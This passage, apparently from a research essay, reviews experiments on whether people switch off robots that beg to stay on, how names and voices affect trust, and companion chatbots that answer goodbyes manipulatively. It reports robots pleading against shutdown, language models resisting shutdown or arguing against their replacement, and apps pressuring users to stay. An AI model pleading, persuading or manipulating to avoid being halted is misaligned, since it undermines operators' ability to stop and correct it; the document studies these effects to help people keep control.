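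They concluded that people see an intelligent, agreeable robot as more alive, and that people felt they owed it something for its help in the game. The waiting times alone don't establish either point. The instructions presented the game as a way to develop the robot's personality, so erasing an intelligent robot may have seemed more wasteful. People may also have let a polite robot finish its sentence, since it began to plead after the timing had started. Enjoyment doesn't explain the effect of intelligence, though, because people enjoyed playing with the intelligent robot less.

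Because the robot begged in all four versions, the experiment can't show what difference the begging made.

### Permission to switch it off

Horstmann and colleagues tested the effect of a robot's plea not to be switched off. Participants first planned a week of activities with Nao, a small humanoid robot, by showing it cards, and then answered its questions, such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The sociable version of the robot said it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself, while the functional version noted the answer and moved on. At the start, the instructor had briefly pointed out the off button along with several other functions, and participants did not know that it would matter later.

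After the second task, a voice over the loudspeaker said that saving the data would take some time and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." With about half of the participants, the robot then cried out, "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared it would "not brighten up again". It stayed silent with the others.

Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 left the robot on (30.2 percent), compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it (2.4 percent). The objection therefore raised the share who left the robot on by about 28 percentage points. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but its size is less certain, with a confidence interval from about 13 to 42 percentage points.

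The robot's manner had no statistically significant effect on whether people switched it off (p = 0.24), but two press reports presented an effect as a finding, in opposite directions. The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018) said that people were less likely to switch off the businesslike robot, and called sociability a disadvantage. Business Insider's *People in a new study struggled to turn off a robot* said that people were "much more likely" to grant the robot's request to stay on after a sociable conversation. The counts below are calculated from the raw shares given in The Register's report.

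| Robot's manner | Did it object? | People who left it on | Average hesitation of those who switched it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociable | Yes | 5 of 21 | 6.2 seconds |
| Functional | Yes | 8 of 22 | 14.4 seconds |
| Sociable | No | None | 5.1 seconds |
| Functional | No | 1 | 4.3 seconds |

If the robot's manner made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 5 of 21 and 8 of 22 would still turn up about half the time. But the experiment can't rule out that a chatty robot is somewhat easier or harder to switch off. With about 21 people in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 40 percentage points or more. To detect a true difference between 24 and 36 percent, the researchers would have needed about 200 people in each group.

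The standard deviation for the functional robot that objected was 15.4 seconds, more than the average wait, so a few very slow people probably account for much of that long average. Liking the robot didn't explain how long people waited. As with the iCat, people weren't slowest to switch off the robot they enjoyed most.

### Why people left it on

Horstmann and colleagues asked the 14 people who had left the robot on why they did so, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for the robot because it expressed fear. Six didn't want to act against its will. Three said they had been given a free choice, two wondered whether the robot would keep talking to them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the robot's outburst.

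The first two reasons belong to *S*, the term in the inequality for the social discomfort of stopping. A 21-year-old man explained that a good human doesn't put anything or anyone in a position to feel fear. Signs of distress also seem to affect how guilty people feel about mistreating a robot in other ways. In Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*, the researcher Wieringa says that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot if it can pretend to be distressed.

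The two people who feared doing something wrong might have switched the robot off if somebody had assured them that it was all right. The button was also awkward to use, because people had to hold it down and a single press only produced a status report. Of the 71 people who tried to switch Nao off, 36 managed it in one attempt, 27 needed two or three, and eight needed between four and seven. Eleven people needed the experimenter's help. An operator who already has doubts might take a failed first attempt as a reason to leave the machine on.

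The loudspeaker's wording affects how much we can conclude from the 28-point difference. The voice permitted people to switch the robot off but didn't order them to, so those who left it on disobeyed nobody. They also had no reason to think that the robot was doing harm, which makes *p* × *H* zero. Yet 41 of the 42 people with a silent robot switched it off, presumably out of habit or because the permission sounded like a hint. When the researchers asked whether the sentence had come across as a request or a free choice, the answers varied widely and averaged almost exactly the middle of the scale. The pressure to switch the robot off was weak, but 30 of the 43 people whose robot objected still did so. Most participants found the decision easy.

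### An order to switch it off

*Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) replaced the permission with a human instruction, which the robot's request then contradicted. Its participants, 106 students in Hungary, switched Nao on themselves and guided it across a table of 21 picture tiles, talking to it in English, a foreign language for them. The experimenter told them to switch it off when they had finished. When they reached for the button, Nao said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

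The headline result is that 35 people (33 percent) did as the robot asked, close to the 30 percent in Horstmann's experiment. Őrsi and colleagues treat the two rates as much the same. At first glance, people seem no more likely to switch off a pleading robot when they are ordered to than when they are allowed to.

The 33 percent, however, measures how many people balked at first, not how many refused for good. It includes people who told the experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room, that they didn't know what to do. The experimenter then assured them that they could safely turn Nao off and it wouldn't be harmed. The paper says that participants turned the robot off "either way".

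This also resolves an apparent conflict with the iCat experiment, in which none of the 38 participants refused to switch the robot off. If a third of people refuse to switch off a begging robot, the chance of that result is less than one in a million. But Bartneck's participants were alone in the room, so someone who felt torn could only wait until the feeling passed, and was counted as switching the robot off slowly. In the Hungarian experiment, the same person could speak up, and was then counted as leaving the robot on.

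| Experiment | What the experimenter said | Robot's plea | People who left it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | Switch it off, which erases its memory | In every session | 0 of 38 |
| Horstmann and colleagues, with objection | You can switch it off if you like | Afraid of not coming back on | 13 of 43 |
| Horstmann and colleagues, without objection | You can switch it off if you like | None | 1 of 42 |
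| Őrsi and colleagues | Switch it off after the task | Afraid of the dark | 35 of 106, including the undecided |

The reassurance may be the most useful detail for the hospital, because a supervisor who hesitates over Ava's plea may need only a colleague to tell her that stopping is safe and that the decision is hers. Őrsi and colleagues didn't set out to test this, and they had no group whose doubts went unanswered. They also had no group with a silent robot, so they couldn't measure the effect of the plea itself.

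### Being above the robot

Őrsi and colleagues tried to imitate an operator's authority over a machine. Some participants had a *superior* position, in which they allowed or forbade each of the robot's moves. Others were the robot's equals, and participant and robot guided each other. A third group only talked to the robot about a route through an imaginary landscape.

Ten of 35 people in the superior position (29 percent) left the robot on, compared with 13 of 38 equals (34 percent) and 12 of 33 people in the talking group (36 percent). The shares are in the order one might expect, but the differences could easily be due to chance, and groups of this size are too small to reliably detect a difference much below 30 percentage points.

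People placed above the robot switched it off faster than other participants did, but took longer to decide to leave it on. The researchers suggest that the robot's plea fit badly with its role as a subordinate that had just been given orders. The slower times come from the ten people in the superior position who left the robot on.

The evidence that positive attitudes towards robots made people likelier to leave Nao on is also thinner than the paper's summary implies. People who left it on and people who switched it off had similar scores for negative attitudes (p = 0.39). A link appeared only in a regression. The first version, with all the candidate variables, didn't fit significantly, so the researchers tried smaller ones until they found the best fit. In that model, each extra point of negative attitude multiplied the odds of switching off by 1.67. Links in a model chosen this way tend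 to look stronger than they are.

In the same regression, people who felt tense about the plea, or uncomfortable with the robot, were more likely to leave it on. The plea may have moved them, or they may have frozen. Őrsi and colleagues say they can't tell which from their experiment. The difference matters for design because a clear procedure should help an operator who has frozen, but one who has taken the machine's side may ignore it.

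Beliefs about minds may also affect whether people switch a robot off. Spatola (2019), in *Switch off a Robot, Switch off a Mind?*, also had a human ask participants to switch off a robot that protested. According to Őrsi and colleagues, people who regarded mind and body as separate tended to be more negative about robots and more likely to switch one off than people who saw the mind as the product of computation. They add that Spatola gives no raw counts of what participants did, which makes the two experiments hard to compare.

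### What hesitation time measures

All three of the experiments with figures report hesitation times, but each team used a different clock.

| Experiment | Clock starts | Clock stops | People who left the robot on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | At the order, before the plea | When the dial reaches "off" | There were none |
| Horstmann and colleagues | After the announcement or the plea | At the first push of the button | Left out |
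| Őrsi and colleagues | After the plea | When the person presses the button, refuses or voices doubt | Included |

The 34.5 seconds for the iCat therefore can't be compared with the 14.4 seconds for the functional Nao or the Hungarian average of 19.6 seconds. The Hungarian times are also the least precise, because the experimenter measured them by hand with a phone's stopwatch.

It is harder to establish why people hesitate. Researchers have often read the delay as empathy, or as a sign that the robot seems alive. Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, point out that nobody had asked the participants, and that Bartneck and his co-authors later conceded that their interpretation had no empirical basis. In Riddoch and Cross's own study, participants in Glasgow spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a 120-centimetre humanoid robot. They then put on safety goggles,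 took a metal mallet and were told to give the robot one hard hit on the head. The experimenter stopped them as soon as they stood up to do it, and then interviewed them.

Of the 65 people whose interviews were usable, 30 said they had needed time to take in the task. Twenty-five had worried about the cost of the robot, and 18 had been thinking about the mallet, which some had expected to be plastic. Thirteen had wondered whether the robot would react, for instance by screaming or hitting back. Seven had spent the time planning how to do the most damage, so a few people who looked reluctant were keen to do the task.

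Sympathy was also common. Sixteen people felt some connection with Pepper, and nine compared hitting it to hitting a child or an animal. But the length of a delay doesn't show whether it came from sympathy, worry about cost, or confusion about the instruction. Hitting a robot is also more violent and more expensive than pressing its off button, so worries about cost should be weaker in the switch-off experiments, but making sense of a strange instruction should take no less time.

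The delay can do harm whatever causes it. Ten extra seconds hardly matter when an agent is cancelling next month's appointments, but they matter much more when people have only about a minute to act, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did.

For most purposes, the share of people who stop the machine is a better measure than the time they take. The Glasgow experiment shows that this share can differ greatly from what people want. Only three participants refused to hit the robot, while thirty-seven said they hadn't wanted to hit it but believed the experiment required it.

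### How the robot looks when it stops

*It was Tragic*, by Agam Oberlender and Hadas Erel, studied the moment of shutdown itself, using the industrial arm that seemed interested in people's screw-sorting. Forty students each spent about two minutes with the arm before the researcher asked them to press the power switch "to prevent overheating". For half of them, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally do, and the arm collapsed. For the other half, the arm first folded slowly into itself.

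The researchers then asked the students to describe the experience. After the collapse, 17 of 20 used negative terms, mostly about death, such as "lifeless" or "looked like it was dying". After the folding motion, 17 of 20 used neutral terms, saying, for example, that the arm had gone to sleep or returned to its place. The other three used negative terms, but not necessarily about death. One of them thought the arm had broken down for a moment.

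So a machine can still seem to die even if it has no face or voice and doesn't plead to stay on. But this arm had nodded at the students in greeting and leaned towards the screws as though curious. An ordinary factory arm does neither, and might not make the same impression when its power goes off.

The experiment didn't measure willingness to stop the arm, and the folding motion could make people either more or less willing to switch it off again. Someone who has watched an arm "die" may be slower to switch it off the next time, and folding might prevent that. But the students who saw the arm fold also rated it as more likeable, more animate and more intelligent, and Bartneck's participants hesitated longest over the robot that was intelligent and agreeable. Only an experiment in which people stop the same machine repeatedly would show which effect is larger.

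A slow fold also has a practical drawback, because the arm keeps moving after the operator presses the button. This is harmless if there are only screws on the table, but not if somebody's hand is in the way. Designers could keep the gentle motion for routine shutdowns and cut the power at once in an emergency. The operator would then see the upsetting abrupt stop only when she already had a strong reason to stop the machine.

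### Objections without a body or a voice

Most AI agents have no robot body, and the virtual Milgram experiment left open whether a plea works in plain text. Some related work by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz at Tufts University bears on this question, although the robot in their experiments protests against a command, not against shutdown. Their paper *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress* reports that protests and signs of distress can lead people to behave more ethically. *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014) reports first results in which people reacted to the protest in much the same way whether or not the robot looked human. The subtitle of *When Robots Object* (Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz) sums up the evidence as favouring "verbal, but not necessarily spoken protest".

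If that carries over to shutdown, an agent's objections would keep much of their force even without a face and voice. It may not, because an agent that objects to shutdown is asking to continue acting rather than to be spared a task.

No one appears to have repeated Horstmann's experiment exactly, or to have run a version in which people decide whether to shut down a language model that objects. Shutdown studies of language models have mostly tested whether the models themselves resist. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions the evidence that they do, noting that in a leading study of thirteen models the resistance came largely from one, Grok 4, and that in another test it disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to shut down. Even a model that takes no action to resist shutdown could still talk an operator out of stopping it.

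A language model trying to avoid shutdown would probably offer sensible-sounding advice rather than say it was afraid of the dark. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) defines a test for shutdown avoidance in text, in which the model warns that the transition is risky, that the organisation has already invested a lot, or that it will lose institutional memory. By the same definition, an aligned model judges the decision on its merits and offers to help with the changeover. The definition describes what to look for and isn't evidence that ordinary models behave this way.

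Such warnings about the transition would raise *C*, the practical burden of stopping, whereas Nao's stated fear of the dark raises *S*. The supervisor with the plain log halts the agent once her belief that something is wrong exceeds 0.40. If a frightened plea adds guilt equivalent to 6 minutes of lost time, she needs a belief of 0.55. If the agent instead persuades her that a restart will take 10 more minutes of phone calls, she needs 0.65. These numbers are also invented. The two cases call for different remedies. She can learn to discount a plea about the dark, but a warning about lost bookings may be true, and she can't tell without checking it against something other than the agent's own account.

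### Limits of the robot experiments

Nearly all the participants in the switch-off experiments were students or other people at a university, with average ages between 21 and 25. They had known the robot for about ten minutes, and for most it was a novelty. None of the Hungarian students had met a humanoid robot before. A supervisor who has worked with Ava for a year may have stopped noticing the voice or grown fond of it.

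Participants also knew they were in an experiment. Horstmann's participants were on camera, and a few in Glasgow suspected a joke or a test of their morals. Obedience to the experimenter may have made it easier to switch the robots off than it would be elsewhere. One Glasgow participant said they would have refused such a request at a friend's house, with the friend's own robot.

The lack of consequences has the opposite effect, because leaving Nao on harmed nobody and a little pity was enough to stop people from switching it off. If the robot had been handing out the wrong pills, *p* × *H* would have been large and many of the 13 would presumably have switched it off. The 28 percentage points are therefore a poor guide to the effect of an objection when the operator knows that people are getting hurt. They may be a better guide to the ordinary case, in which she only vaguely suspects a problem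 and hears a plea before she has looked into it.

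## Machines with a name and a voice

Many products have a name and a friendly voice, but few beg to stay on. A name and voice alone may do little to keep an operator from switching a system off. In Horstmann's experiment, everyone whose chatty robot didn't object switched it off, after about five seconds on average.

Those participants didn't have to judge whether the robot was doing anything wrong, but an operator who half suspects a fault does. A persona could affect her in two ways. She might find it ruder to interrupt Ava than to stop a system she monitors through a log, which raises *S*, the social discomfort of stopping. Or she might think that Ava sounds competent and that the odd cancellations are probably correct, which lowers *p*, her belief that something is wrong. An operator with a high *S* holds back despite wanting to stop the system, while one with a low *p* feels no conflict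 because she sees no reason to stop it.

### A car called Iris

The best-known experiment on a machine's name and voice is about trust, so it bears mainly on *p*. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) randomly assigned 100 people in a driving simulator to an ordinary car, a car that could control its own steering and speed, or the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded human voice. Drivers of both self-driving cars heard much the same explanations, from the experimenter in the unnamed car and from the recorded voice in Iris.

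After a six-minute drive, participants answered eight questions about trust, such as how willing they were to give up control to the car. Near the end of a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit them. Waytz and colleagues had designed this crash to be almost impossible to avoid and clearly the other driver's fault. They recorded each participant's heart rate, and 42 students watched videos of the participants and rated how startled they looked. The researchers counted a calm reaction as a sign of trust.

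In the table, the scores for trust, calm and blame are standardised, so 0 is roughly the average for all participants.

| Measure | Ordinary car | Self-driving car | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of a mind the car seemed to have (0 to 10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Trust, from the questionnaire | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calm after the crash | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Blame for the car and its makers | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
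| Share of time looking away | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

In the questionnaire, people didn't trust Iris significantly more than the plain self-driving car (p = 0.14). Waytz and colleagues found a significant difference, of 0.48 standard deviations, only when they combined the questionnaire with the reactions to the crash. Most of the evidence for greater trust therefore comes from how calmly people reacted to the crash, where the difference was 0.68 standard deviations.

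Calm may not measure trust, though. People said they trusted the plain self-driving car much more than the ordinary car, but they were no calmer when it crashed. If calm reflected trust, they should have been calmer. A familiar voice in the car might simply soothe people, as a passenger's would.

Waytz and colleagues concluded that people trusted Iris more because it seemed to have a mind. But they measured "mind" by asking how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. Someone who rates a car highly on these abilities is already saying that it drives well, so we should expect the ratings to be linked to trust. Their analysis also placed all three cars on a single scale, so part of the link must come from the large gap between the ordinary car and the other two.

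The result on blame may matter more for halting. People blamed Iris and its makers less than the plain self-driving car and its makers, by 0.44 standard deviations, and one of the questions behind this score was whether the car should be destroyed. A supervisor reviewing a bad week might be slower to withdraw Ava than a nameless program. However, Waytz and colleagues expected people to be lenient because another driver had caused the crash. When an agent cancels the wrong appointments, nobody else is at fault, and people could blame it more because it seems able to think ahead.

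General Motors paid for part of the research, and carmakers have an obvious interest in trust. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone took back control.

### Taking back control

Taking the wheel from a self-driving car is a way of halting an AI system. *Elaborating Feedback Strategies for Maintaining* distinguishes a handover, which the car starts, from a proactive takeover, which the driver starts because she wants to steer. Pressing stop on a booking agent resembles a proactive takeover. The paper treats drivers' unwillingness to let the car drive as a safety problem and tests a virtual co-driver as one form of feedback. Designers may thus add a persona hoping that people will halt the machine less often, which could be the right aim if the machine drives better than people do.

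*Conversational voice agents are preferred and lead to better driving performance* reports a study of handovers from car to driver. Its 24 participants each made four simulated trips, one with each of four assistants. The assistant was either a voice alone or a Nao robot in the car, and it spoke either tersely ("Exit ahead") or conversationally ("We are entering a new road"). When the car met fog, a tunnel, roadworks or a jaywalker, the assistant told the driver to take over, leaving 4.5 seconds to do so.

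The average takeover time was between 1.40 and 1.46 seconds with every assistant. This is weak evidence that a persona does no harm, because the assistant itself was asking drivers to take over, so any persuasiveness its manner added would have favoured halting. The researchers also used the same wording for the takeover requests in both styles.

More worryingly, when the researchers paused the simulation and asked what was happening on the road, drivers knew less with the conversational assistants, although 17 of the 24 ranked one of these first. The researchers suspect that drivers relied on a pleasant assistant to tell them what they needed to know. Drivers who do this may still respond promptly to a request, and those in the study even steered more steadily afterwards with the conversational assistants. But drivers who rely on an assistant in this way are less likely to notice a danger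 that it misses.

The results for the robot complicate this explanation. Drivers trusted the robot more than the voice alone and glanced at it often, yet they knew more about the road when it was there, so more trust evidently doesn't always mean less attention. People also looked away from the road no more with Iris than in the plain self-driving car, though they hardly looked away in either.

All four assistants in that experiment could speak, so it can't show what a voice adds. *Anthropomorphic Design and Self-Reported Behavioral Trust* (Lawson-Guidigbe, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues, 2023) compared a car that had only displays, alert tones and vibrations with one that had a voice assistant and one whose assistant had both a voice and a visible figure. Trust after takeover requests did not differ significantly between the three cars, whether the warning was 60 seconds or 10. Together with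 the questionnaire about Iris, this suggests that a voice adds little to the trust people report.

Drivers' reported trust can also be a poor guide to their behaviour. In the simulator experiment reported in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, some drivers had to ask the assistant for information. They obeyed its takeover requests less often when the information was right only 67 percent of the time than when it was always right, but their stated trust didn't change. An assistant's reliability may therefore affect what drivers do without affecting the trust they report, and the same could be true of its name and voice.

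### Name, voice or life story

Iris got its name, gender and voice together, so nobody can tell which made drivers calmer. University of Michigan's *Sound familiar?* (2025) describes a study of voice alone, in which people reported trusting a self-driving car more when its voice resembled their own, particularly in gender. The study compared one voice with another, so it doesn't show the effect of giving a silent machine a voice, but it does suggest that Ava's effect could depend on who is supervising it.

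In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) came closest to separating the effect of a name from that of a life story. They asked 101 people to watch a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy robot, then handed them a mallet and told them to strike it. Some people were given nothing to read beforehand. Others first read that the robot was Frank, who was friendly but easily distracted, liked to play and whose favourite colour was red. The experimenter then told them to strike "Frank". The remaining people read about an unnamed "object" that had been around the laboratory for months, had got out of the building the week before and had behaved oddly ever since.

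People hesitated for an average of 3.53 seconds with no story, 5.44 seconds after Frank's story and 6.06 seconds after the unnamed object's story. The difference between the two stories was not significant, so Frank's name and personality had no detectable effect beyond that of having a history. No one was given the name without a story, and Ava, which has a name but no history, is much closer to that untested condition.

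The overall effect of a story is uncertain. Darling and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the direction they expected, and got p-values just under 0.05. Two-tailed tests would have given about 0.09. The effect was clear only when the robot lay still, where a story raised average hesitation from 2.58 to 6.45 seconds. When the robot moved, the averages were 4.44 seconds without a story and 5.05 with one, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers suggest that the toy's simple movements may have disappointed people who had just read about its adventures. If so, a backstory might also do little to make supervisors hesitate to halt an agent whose work they watch all day.

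The experiment gives better evidence than most that people hesitated out of sympathy. After striking the robot, participants filled in a standard questionnaire on how much compassion they usually feel for others. Those with above-average scores had hesitated for 6.39 seconds and the rest for 3.55. Among participants whose robot didn't move, more compassionate people hesitated longer if they had read a story (a correlation of 0.37), but not if they hadn't (−0.12). Worry about breaking something expensive, which many people in the Glasgow mallet experiment mentioned, wouldn't produce this pattern. The robot was also a toy that participants received as a gift for taking part.

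A story can therefore raise *S*, at least when stopping means smashing the machine. The supervisor can usually start Ava again.

### Operators who name their own robots

Nearly all the participants in these experiments had just met the machine. Military bomb-disposal crews work with the same robots for months. For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 American personnel who had done so. Their robots, remote-controlled vehicles that inspected and dismantled bombs, couldn't talk and weren't designed to be humanlike, but many crews named them. One team had a robot called Fido, and an operator called Edison named his Ed. An Army sergeant talked to his robot, Elly, as he guided it, and called it "honey".

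Crews tended to name robots they had used for a long time, and one team leader said that younger, more playful teams did it more. So attachment may have led to naming at least as often as the reverse. A name that a company gives its product before anyone has used it might have a weaker effect.

Everyone Carpenter interviewed defined a robot as a tool or a machine. They also described a sense of loss when one blew up, though nothing like the loss of a colleague. The team leader said he felt angry and a little melancholy, but also glad that the bomb had hit the robot and not him, and he called the robot a "poor little fella." Another man said that a friend who lost a robot found a sign outside the next day, written as if by the robot, asking why he had killed it.

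The interviewees said that danger to the robot didn't affect their decisions. Elly's operator was the most ambivalent, answering "yes and no". He would always send a robot before a person, but he preferred to keep one he knew, because each robot had its quirks and a new one would take time to learn. In the inequality, that reason is part of *C*, the practical burden. A supervisor who has learned to work with Ava could have the same reason to keep it, even if she feels no affection for it.

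The operators interviewed make dangerous decisions in their work, so their answers are more relevant than those of students with a toy. But the alternative to risking the robot was often to send a colleague in a bomb suit. Even strong affection for Elly would hardly change that decision, so the interviews can't show whether affection would matter when no life was at risk. Risking a robot also differs from halting one, because a remote-controlled vehicle makes no decisions that its operator could overrule.

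The soldiers may also have described themselves too favourably. Those who pride themselves on their judgement have reason to deny that they would hesitate over a machine, and Carpenter had no record of their decisions to check their answers against. She is less confident than they were. PBS's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* quotes her as saying, "If you feel emotionally attached to something, it will affect your decision-making." In the dissertation, she writes that the interviews gave less information on this point and recommends more research.

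### Enjoyment and perceived risk

People may also keep a machine running because they enjoy it. In October 2026, the University of Kansas reported in *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* that Andrew Chen and colleagues had surveyed 277 users of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Users who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more. Those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk in it and had less intention of giving it up. Giving up an assistant would be a form of halting it.

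In Chen's analysis, seeing the assistant as humanlike was linked to lower perceived risk mainly through enjoyment, with no direct link between the two. The indirect link was stronger when people felt more comfortable. Chen attributes this to users judging the technology by how it makes them feel because they can't inspect it. If he is right, a pleasant voice lowers *p* without giving the user information about whether the system is safe.

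The survey can't establish this, because nobody assigned the users their assistants. Chen used structural equation modelling, which estimates how strongly variables are linked along paths that the researcher has drawn beforehand. Suppose, in a simplified version of his model, that A is how humanlike the assistant seems, E is enjoyment and R is perceived risk. If A affects R only by way of E, the correlations should satisfy

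**r(A,R) = r(A,E) × r(E,R)**

In Chen's explanation, people enjoy an assistant more when it seems humanlike, and that enjoyment makes them see less security risk. With invented correlations of 0.5 between humanlikeness and enjoyment and −0.4 between enjoyment and perceived risk, the correlation between humanlikeness and perceived risk should be −0.2. The same figure follows if people who enjoy their assistant come to see it as both more humanlike and safer, or if people who worry less about security enjoy the assistant more and then start to treat it as a person. The three explanations fit the data equally well, but only in Chen's would a less humanlike voice make people more alert to the risk.

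A trait not included in the model could also produce the pattern. For example, trusting people might enjoy their assistants, see them as humanlike and worry little about security. A survey of current users also leaves out people who have given up their assistants, whose reasons would be the most useful.

In the online experiment with a financial adviser, people who dealt with a more humanlike system saw less risk in its advice, which gives some support to Chen's order of events. But intending to keep a speaker in the kitchen is very different from deciding to let an agent go on cancelling appointments. The loss from stopping may also matter much more to people who are attached to a companion chatbot than to users of Siri.

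### Less resistance to a machine

The evidence so far suggests that people are less suspicious of humanlike systems, but in conversation they can resist a system more when they think it is human. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which Tomaino and Jung instructed an AI to change people's minds. The AI presented itself to some participants as a person and to others as an AI. Those who thought they were talking to a person argued back. The others disagreed less openly, used "but" and "however" less often, gave fewer reasons for their own view, and were persuaded more.

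Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but don't expect to change an AI's, so they don't bother to argue with it. This makes them easier to persuade, because people who argue have to think of reasons for their position and become surer of it. Participants argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank, when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded or gave them the goal of persuading it. The advantage also shrank when participants got a one-way message they couldn't answer, as expected if it depends on how much people argue.

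Suppose the supervisor questions the cancellations and learns that the consultant is on leave. If a colleague told her this, she might object that another doctor covered the clinic last time, and so remain suspicious. If a plain program gave the explanation, she might accept it without looking for an objection. A less humanlike agent could then lower *p* more than a humanlike one.

Lu and Tormala at Stanford explain a similar result differently. In their experiments, described in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people were more receptive to an opposing message if they believed it came from an AI. They considered an AI better informed than a person, less biased and less intent on persuading them. This advantage doesn't depend on anyone arguing back, so it is hard to reconcile with Tomaino's finding about one-way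 messages, unless people can be more receptive to a message without being more persuaded by it.

An earlier debate experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4 provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. According to Reason, participants moved further towards their opponent's view when they believed the opponent was an AI. However, they had to guess whether it was an AI, and some may have guessed yes because their opponent argued so well.

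Tomaino and Jung varied whether people thought they were dealing with a person, not how humanlike a known AI seemed. The hospital's supervisor knows that Ava and the log are both software, so none of these experiments tests the difference between them. A warm voice might make Ava seem open to persuasion, and the supervisor would then argue more and stay suspicious longer. Or she might still see Ava as a fixed program with a pleasant voice, and then she could trust it more without arguing more.

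Arguing with a system also differs from halting it, and the participants were discussing opinions, with nothing to switch off. An operator who thinks it is pointless to argue with a program might accept what it tells her, or she might skip the argument and press stop.

### Telling social cost from suspicion

If people halt the agent less often when it appears as Ava than when it appears as a plain log, the hospital needs to know whether the cause is a higher *S* or a lower *p*, because the remedies differ. The table uses the same invented figures for the plain log as before. With that log, the supervisor's belief *p* is 0.50, above the 0.40 she needs to halt the agent. In one column, Ava's persona raises *S* from 1 minute to 7. In the other, it leaves *S* at 1 minute but lowers *p* to 0.35.

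| Situation | Persona raises social cost | Persona lowers suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| At first | Belief 0.50, needs 0.55: doesn't halt | Belief 0.35, needs 0.40: doesn't halt |
| A colleague removes the awkwardness of stopping | Belief 0.50, needs 0.40: halts | Belief 0.35, needs 0.40: doesn't halt |
| A patient's complaint doubles the odds that something is wrong | Belief 0.67, needs 0.55: halts | Belief 0.52, needs 0.40: halts |

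Reassurance works only if the supervisor already wants to stop the agent. A complaint works in both cases here because it gives her a reason to suspect the agent that is independent of its manner. Better evidence about the patients is therefore the safer remedy when a hospital can't tell which effect it is dealing with.

An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by having people supervise the same faulty agent with or without a persona. Before each decision about whether to halt it, they would estimate the probability that the agent was making a mistake. If the persona lowers suspicion, their estimates should be lower, but people with the same estimate should halt both versions equally often. If it makes halting more socially uncomfortable, the estimates should match, but people with the same estimate should halt the agent with the persona less often. Asking for an estimate might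 make people more suspicious, so the experiment should include some supervisors who aren't asked, to check whether the question changes how often people press stop.

The same method could separate the effect of the name from the effects of the voice and the life story. Giving or withholding each would make eight versions of the agent, including one with only a name.

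## Chatbots people are attached to: goodbyes and withdrawals

In most of the experiments on names and voices, people had known the machine for less than an hour. Many people talk to the same chatbot for months, and some come to think of it as a friend or partner, even though it has no body and often no voice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites a 12-week study of 25 users in which these relationships mostly formed gradually, through repeated conversation. If this attachment makes people reluctant to stop a machine, they should show it when they end a conversation with the chatbot or when its maker withdraws it.

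### Ending a conversation

Most people close the app without saying goodbye, but some say it first, which gives the chatbot a chance to respond before they leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found goodbyes in 23 percent of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12 percent of conversations in two other collections. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of the longest, so the people most involved with a chatbot are the most likely to give it this chance.

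The researchers tested how companion apps respond to goodbyes by having the language model GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." They repeated this 200 times on each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies were manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, and including it would lower the overall figure to 31 percent. GPT-4o had sent only a few messages before each goodbye, so the apps weren't reacting to signs of attachment.

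The researchers then tested five of the tactics on people. In the main experiment, 1,161 participants chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then had to send a goodbye. Jessie replied either neutrally or with one of five messages taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how much they would want to stop using the app.

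| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Difference in time from neutral, in standard deviations | Wish to give up the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | – | 46 |
| Hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 1.02 | 43 |
| Restraint ("No, you're not going") | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 0.52 | 74 |
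| Pressure to answer ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 0.60 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 0.44 | 48 |
| Neediness ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 0.38 | 70 |

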